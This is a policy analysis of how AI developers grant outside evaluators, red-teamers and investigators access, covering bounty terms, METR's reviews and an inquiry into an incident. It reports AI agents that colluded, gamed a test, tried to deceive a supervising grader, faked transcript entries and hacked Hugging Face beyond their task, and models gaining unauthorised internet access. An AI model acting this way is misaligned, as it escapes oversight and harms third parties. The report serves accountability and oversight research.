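|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty, with a promise not to sue researchers whom Anthropic judges to be in good faith | Out of scope for that bounty. Separate routes: an email address, a public form for biology jailbreaks, an open programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and a private biology bounty |
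| OpenAI | Bounty | Public safety bounty that excludes jailbreaks; private biology bounty |
| Google | Bounty | Jailbreaks excluded; feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Bounty | Out of scope for the bounty; an email address |
| Meta | Bounty | Jailbreaks excluded |

The clearest legal promises cover security bugs, such as a fault that lets one customer read another's data. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic's bounty rules dated May 2026 still exclude jailbreaks and let the company decide "in our sole determination" who acted in good faith. OpenAI went further in 2024, when its bounty rules promised safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed the policy.

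The public bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers some safety problems. For example, researchers can report that text planted on a website hijacks a customer's AI agent and makes it leak private data. The hijack must work at least half the time. An attack that works once in ten attempts would not qualify, although a criminal could still succeed by trying repeatedly.

Both companies also pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat their biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 and free use of the model for testing. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme need the company's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to send a biology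 jailbreak. That seems too strong for Anthropic, which has a public form for reporting such jailbreaks.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 has no such agreement. Anyone can submit a finding, tell other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure. Another possible reason is that publishing a software flaw helps defenders fix it, while publishing a route to weapons information mostly helps attackers. That would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it is less clear why it should stop a researcher from saying that a safeguard failed and has since been repaired.

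In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, offered developers a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue over good-faith tests, including those that bypass its technical protections, and to waive conflicting terms to a limited extent. The statement covers research into "unintended" outcomes as well as security flaws. Anthropic's HackerOne listing in May did not show that it had adopted the statement.

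Even where a developer makes this promise, a watchdog may not be fully protected. To be covered, a tester must report the research to the company and use the results mainly to make the system safer or more secure. A group that gathers evidence for a regulator or a newspaper might struggle to show that it qualifies.

### Would protection shelter misuse?

Developers have a serious reason to resist blanket protection. Anthropic points out that attackers and professional security testers perform many of the same actions, and that what differs is who does the work and under what authorisation. A filter that reads only the prompt can't reliably detect either. If a developer exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would claim to be researchers too.

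Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This is a good answer for the legal promise, since a developer could still sue a criminal and would give up very little. It is less convincing for accounts. If a developer leaves open the account of someone planning an attack, closing it later won't take back what that person has already learned from the model.

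Vetting by a third party could help. A university or nonprofit would approve its own researchers and give them access through its own keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to that organisation. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a standard research clause to developers' terms, combined with ethical oversight.

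Vetting addresses much of the objection because it provides the information about users' identity and purpose that the filter lacks. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk security work only until it can limit access to "known good actors". Anthropic and OpenAI already trust some outsiders to attack their safeguards in private biology bounties. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who chooses those people and what they may publish.

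Third-party vetting has weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could pick only a few partners and leave out its critics. A university that is held responsible for misuse may turn down the riskiest projects, and an artist like Southen or a small watchdog may have no university affiliation. Tests that involve no dangerous material, such as checking whether a chatbot favours its maker's products, pose little risk of misuse, so vetting them would mostly add delay.

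## What do developers' access programmes offer, and on what terms?

Developers' access programmes let chosen outsiders see far more than any customer does, including unreleased models and internal test results. In return, the outsiders accept limits on what they examine and publish. Much of what the public knows about these terms comes from METR's reports.

### From invitation to publication

Either a developer or an outside evaluator can propose a project. In late 2025, METR was raising money for a plan to assess, with frontier AI companies, whether the industry as a whole posed a near-term risk of losing control of its systems (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part. Someone at Anthropic suggested a separate project, in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring.

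The developer has to agree in either case. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence from the company. For example, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in it.

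The two sides then negotiate a contract. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate its agreements with the four companies. Evaluators also have to control what their own staff know. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

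The agreement also settles which models the evaluator will examine, and when, so the results can be out of date by the time they are published. A METR review published in November 2026 covered the risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15, nearly four months earlier.

Some evaluators charge the developer a fee, but METR does not. It uses free model credits but can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees. METR doesn't seem to need the companies' money, since donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

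The developer usually sees a draft of the evaluator's report before publication. It can point out mistakes and ask the evaluator to remove secrets. Contracts differ most in what happens if the evaluator refuses. Under some, the developer can block the whole report. Under others, it can only remove particular facts, and the evaluator may be free to tell readers that the developer removed them.

### Testing before release

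In pre-release testing, an evaluator gets access to one model shortly before the developer launches it. The evaluator often has to hurry because the company is waiting to sell the model. METR published summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

These tests mostly examine the model, so the evaluator may see few of the company's records. Publication has also been fairly restricted. METR has said that some of its earlier arrangements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. A developer with the right to approve reports could hold back an unwelcome result or delay it until after the model's launch.

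Testing just before a launch also misses the months when only the developer's staff use the model. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, as the Hugging Face attack later showed. OpenAI now plans to let outside groups test models during training, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. That could give evaluators more time, and the company could still change the model in response to their findings.

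### Reviewing a developer's own risk report

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is at a certain level and gives its evidence. METR has reviewed several of these reports. The reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the argument, which requires seeing more of the evidence than the public does.

The first of these reviews dealt with sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately work against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without the redactions planned for the public version, and METR (2025) then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both sides revised their documents several times. Because METR had seen what Anthropic removed, it could tell readers that it judged the redactions reasonable on balance.

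Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received that version on March 3 and published its review on March 12.

A reviewer who checks redactions may still miss evidence that the developer never put in the report. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The report summarised internal tests, a staff survey and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, but much of the underlying evidence was not public. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR (2026) did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave this material out.

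These terms still allowed METR (2026) to say in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix describing the differences.

### One survey across four companies

A review of this kind starts from the developer's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead chose the question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. The question was whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

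The process had several steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. METR's assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
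4. The company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on the earlier contracts because METR could publish unwelcome conclusions. METR reported that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made those deployments hard to shut down.

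But the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told.

Companies could also leave silently at any time before they approved the release of their information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it took part. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good working relationships affected some of its choices.

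The arrangement probably made sense for a first attempt, because four competitors shared information for the same assessment and might have refused on tougher terms. METR planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer for a period, with access to its internal systems. In one short version of this, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR published an account in March 2026. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research.

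In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The teams would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives an evaluator.

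Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. A firm as large as Accenture is unlikely to depend on this one fee, but it may still want the contract renewed.

METR followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees got company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

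An embedded evaluator can ask the company's engineers in person what a document means, and may come across material that nobody would have thought to send to an outside reader. Embedded evaluators also see much more that the company wants to keep secret, which led to a dispute over what they could publish.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised evaluators independence. Anthropic's Amodei said in September that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". That month, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

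In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks, cited on October 13 in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They said the companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

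The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, such a ban could hamper evaluations. Depending on the wording, it might also stop a group like METR from comparing several companies at once.

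Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked.

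That right amounts to editorial control, at least for a time. It has some justification, because a newcomer may well misread an unfamiliar system, and an alarming mistake would be hard to correct. But Anthropic could deal with that by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply, without having the power to stop the report. The sign-off rule probably covered Faculty, which had been working with Anthropic for only a few weeks.

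Anthropic's description of its older partnerships was also incomplete. A week after the Reuters story, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. All three authors work with METR, which had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. Anthropic used neither power, and METR changed none of its conclusions. So Anthropic seems to have behaved as it told Reuters, though its contract allowed it to do otherwise.

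Other contracts were apparently more generous. Stan reports that Reuters saw one stating that the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

### The terms that followed

Jurkovic and colleagues started their review before Anthropic announced METR's embedded team on October 15, and they expected later work to have different terms. On November 5, METR published two pieces of work for which it had much deeper access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

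These terms are close to those OpenAI had described to Reuters. They improve on those of the spring survey, in which METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant. Readers of the November work learn in the first paragraph that Anthropic had redaction rights, and can look for descriptions of every cut that mattered to the conclusions.

Anthropic used those rights heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

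This makes the conclusions difficult to check. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another expert might reasonably have reached a different view from the same evidence, but outside experts cannot examine it.

The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what METR could conclude with this access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike Anthropic, it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed a threshold that the company had set as an early warning.

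METR had read a private version of the same risk report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

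The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But many readers would have taken it to mean that the company was well below 2, and only someone who had seen the private version could have corrected them.

Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish "key findings" without editorial control. The November terms seem to keep that promise if "key findings" means only conclusions, but they don't keep it if the phrase also covers the evidence behind those conclusions.

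### Why developers limit access

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. A company may spend heavily on failed experiments before it finds a training method that works, and a rival that reads about the method can use it without that expense. The company can't undo the disclosure. When Reuters published its story, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. Redactions can also serve the public interest, because a published method could help a less careful developer build a dangerous model sooner.

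Embedded staff increase the risk of confidential information leaking between companies, even if they are honest. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Someone who learns at one of these companies that an expensive approach failed might reveal it at the next through a casual remark or a surprised look. Codenames and small teams reduce this risk but can't remove it.

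Outside groups also give attackers another place to look for a developer's secrets. In March 2026 someone stole a key that METR used for public models and ran up a substantial credit bill. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes no one got anything sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could fairly ask whether a small nonprofit can protect secrets that well-funded attackers want.

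A full description of how a company filters requests about biological weapons would help an evaluator judge the filter but would also help an attacker get around it. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about safeguard documents in general.

User privacy is another concern. An evaluator checking whether a company catches misuse may want to read real conversations, which can include medical questions, business plans and the names of people who never used the product. Customers didn't agree to let outside researchers read these conversations. A developer can remove names or supply a sample, but then the evaluator has to trust the developer's choice of what to remove or include.

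Finally, assessments take up employees' time. The employees who can answer an evaluator's questions about safety are often the ones who would otherwise be fixing safety problems. METR thanked employees at all four companies in its survey for their substantial effort. Repeating a developer's tests in full also uses a lot of computing power.

These are good reasons to withhold particular facts and to be careful about who gets access. They are much weaker reasons for letting a developer veto a whole report, since an evaluator can usually state a conclusion about risk without explaining how to train a model. A developer can also reduce the practical problems of privacy and staff time by preparing data and setting aside people to help.

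Trade secrets are harder to handle because, as a person with experience of such dealings told Reuters, they can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The November assessment is a clear example, since details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research are both evidence about a serious danger and what a competitor would most like to know.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much evidence as possible. If evaluators give only a verdict, outside scientists can't form their own view or tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra also points out that developers mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because private sharing is socially and legally difficult. The public should therefore want rivals to have some of the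 information a developer would rather keep from them, such as a better way to monitor agents. Cotra accepts that evaluators will still have to redact some intellectual property.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Form and example | Scope | Payment | Publication | Access to internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing: METR on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | One model before launch | No fee to METR; free credits from developers | Some earlier METR contracts required the developer's approval | Usually limited |
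| Review of a risk report: METR on Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | The developer's argument and its evidence | No fee | Anthropic could veto or redact the October 2026 review, but did neither | The unredacted or internal report, often with further evidence |
| Survey across companies: METR's Frontier Risk Report | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | No fee; companies supplied model access | Companies approved non-public facts but not the report, and could leave silently | Non-public information that each company supplied |
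| Embedded evaluation by an established partner: METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | No fee | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | Internal tools and extensive non-public data |
| Embedded evaluation by a new partner: Faculty at Anthropic | Continuing work inside the company | Anthropic pays | Anthropic signs off reports by new evaluators | "Employee-like" access, under Amodei's general commitment |

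## What did outside investigators get in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case?

In the summer of 2026, METR helped investigate something that models had already done, whereas its reviews and surveys mostly deal with what a developer's models might do. It published the terms of its access in unusual detail.

On July 7, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, worked together on ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible.

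### Two days that became six

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, were to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, so they worked there for six days in all. They took no fee but received free model credits worth about $400,000.

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

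1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations.

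The return visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Most seemed to be missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity.

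OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, this time from every agent that a simple search linked to the main message board. When the investigators repeated their check, they found the exact point at which an agent wrote the message for 93 of the 100 messages. METR estimates that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. The investigators also had the board's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files.

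The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. A report based on the planned two days would probably have missed this. OpenAI may have chosen the first transcripts in good faith, but those transcripts left out most of what happened. The investigators could measure how much was missing because they had a second record, the message board, to compare the transcripts with.

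### What the public learned

According to the report, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. Earlier coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators found that most were looking for information about the program that scored their work, so that they could fool it. The agents believed this program would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed with an answer they had worked out within hours. The new explanation is arguably more worrying, because it means the agents put most of their effort into deceiving the system they thought was supervising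 them.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

The findings on concealment are less certain. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked entries, though all the ones investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very little about deceiving people. METR acknowledges that a transcript might not reveal tampering that was successful enough.

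The investigators answered OpenAI's own question by concluding that the test, ExploitGym, had contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The conclusion seems well supported and is useful to anyone else who runs ExploitGym, though it is also convenient for OpenAI because other people designed the test.

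### What the investigators couldn't examine

The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, but the investigators saw only one transcript, which they had requested, from the first eleven days. OpenAI attested that the investigators were not missing any critical steps from those days.

OpenAI said it chose the start date because an agent first gained administrator control of an internal software system that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account support the end date. Checking the start date was outside the investigators' remit. The period excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after July 13. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation were also out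 of scope.

The investigators also couldn't query the unreleased model behind most of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped hack another company, but it kept the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again or something worse.

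The outside investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. It is still unclear why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR thinks an external process probably killed them. The agents' transcripts don't establish whether OpenAI's staff stopped them deliberately. If they did, that would affect how we judge the company's response.

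The three investigators had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. These agents mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators' agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another described a malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

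The investigators thought that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked samples by hand but still had to rely on it heavily. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Their counts are therefore probably more reliable where they had a separate check, as with the 100 messages, than where they relied on a model to judge motives.

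### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators included labeled paraphrases of others. The exact wording is often the evidence for the agents' motives, so readers of the public version have a harder time judging those motives for themselves.

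OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. According to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text. OpenAI gave feedback on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report, but they did not see that report before both came out on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) described both reports as published by OpenAI.

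The investigators said in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these concerns affected judgment calls they made during "the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions" on the questions in scope.

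The pressure doesn't mean the findings are wrong, and few investigators would have disclosed it so openly. But readers can't tell which passages it affected. It could have softened the description of OpenAI's conduct, for example, without changing any of the numbers. The investigators' assurance covers their claims, but they might have emphasised different things if they had not needed another invitation.

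### The access METR had asked for

On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR published a list of what outside researchers would need to investigate such an incident thoroughly. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that list with what the investigators got.

| What METR said a thorough inquiry needs | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysing data; no access to the main model |
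| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts covering just over 90% of activity on the main board from July 7 to 13; one earlier transcript |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data, for example to count similar incidents | Causes in training were out of scope |
| For a deeper inquiry, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Causes in training were out of scope |
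| Freedom to ask whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Assessment of whether the developer's fixes address the cause | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site; four weeks from agreement to publication |

The investigators got much of what they needed to reconstruct the attack, but almost nothing that would explain how training had produced agents willing to carry it out, so their report is only a partial guide to preventing another attack. METR also said in its July list, however, that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report fits that description and has the word "brief" in its title.

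### Was it independent?

Critics first objected to the investigation's scope. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The investigators gave a similar account, reporting that virtually all their data came from July 7 or later. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests and whether it had given them unrestricted logs for the whole operation.

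The letter also said that, after the report came out, other researchers without any special access found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. These researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and cut off access to it. METR's team had reported that, according to OpenAI staff, the company's models had been improvising message boards since at least May, but the team couldn't pursue the wider pattern because it was out of scope.

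Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One thought it unacceptable to have a model from the incident analyse the transcripts, because the method would fail if the models were colluding. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR's future access depended on the company's goodwill. This critic praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI's terms.

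Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

In their defence, the investigators say that OpenAI gave them a lot and was also under time pressure. While the company's own inquiry was still under way, its staff answered questions, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the limits on how fast the team could use its models. METR says that OpenAI was "very forthcoming" and that the exercise set an excellent precedent. Several of the report's weaknesses are known only because the investigators published them. On LessWrong, one reader noted that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its data fell short, and another thought the report was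 much better than having only the company's account.

Both sides have a point, partly because they are judging different things. The report is good evidence about what the agents did that week, because the investigators checked whether their data was complete and reached their own conclusions. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct, which the investigation mostly didn't cover.

The investigators relied heavily on the agents' readable chains of thought. Safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, warned that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on September 3, could make such investigations harder. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI disclosed that the model was "less monitorable".

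### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic also had incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the open internet during four cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August.

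Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. In September it announced a signed agreement. It said METR would have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

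Unlike OpenAI's terms, these let METR look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, and they give it weeks instead of days. The agreement seems to cover only the four tests. Anthropic said it would separately assess an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. On December 5, its home page featured the Hugging Face report and other work on Anthropic, but nothing on these incidents. If the inquiry started in September, the first eight weeks ended in November at the latest. METR had said in July that a full investigation could take months, so a delay wouldn't necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was separate and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it can't replace an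 investigation of the transcripts.

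## Why might cooperative access fail a watchdog?

METR learned a great deal through its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a watchdog might do badly under the same agreements because it is looking for things a developer would rather keep hidden. Critics of cooperative access mostly argue that it limits what even an honest evaluator can see and say. The developer chooses the evaluator, sets the questions, controls the documents, binds the evaluator to secrecy and decides whether to invite it back, and it also gets credit for allowing the evaluation.

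### Choosing the evaluator and the questions

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an unpaid evaluator or hires a paid one. Few outsiders get access. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the people who ran them and their funders, and found that developers had run 68% themselves. The same few outside groups kept appearing at different companies, and some had received money from a developer they helped to evaluate.

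Developers may be picking friendly groups, or there may be few groups that can do the work. System cards can't show which explanation is right, because they don't list the groups a developer turned away. OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen its latest assessors for being lenient. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered them credible partners but objected to the terms, which fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

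A developer's control over the questions probably matters more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also says they may help confirm such claims. That role leaves out any subject the company has made no claims about.

But this control varies. METR chose the question for its survey of four companies, and six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face inquiry resembled ones it had already proposed. Making assessment compulsory might not produce better questions either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

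The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators usually look for proof that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. That description fits many tests of dangerous abilities, but it fits METR's reviews of risk reports less well. In those reviews, the developer has to argue that its models are safe enough, and METR has found one such argument inadequate.

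### Missing documents and secrets

Withholding documents may do more harm than redacting reports, though redaction has caused the most public argument. An evaluator knows what a developer has cut from the evaluator's draft, and METR's recent contracts let it tell readers about the cuts. But an evaluator may never find out about a document that nobody showed it. The investigators at OpenAI could check their transcripts against the agents' message board, but they would have had no similar way to check the emails in which managers discussed a release.

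Confidentiality also restricts what an evaluator can do with the evidence it gets. Suppose a watchdog's employee working inside a developer reads an email in which a manager agrees to skip a required safety test. The employee can raise it with the company, and may be able to publish a general conclusion. Unless the law protects the disclosure, they probably can't give the email to a journalist, attach it to a complaint or pass it to lawyers who are suing the company. A court or regulator might be able to demand the email, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

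The agreement could even make public evidence harder to use. The Midas Project criticised OpenAI over its missing risk tiers using only published documents. If its staff had already seen OpenAI's internal tier assignments in confidence, the company could have claimed that the criticism drew on secrets, and a small nonprofit might well have decided to say nothing. It is hard to know how often this happens, because evaluators bound to secrecy can't describe it.

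### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

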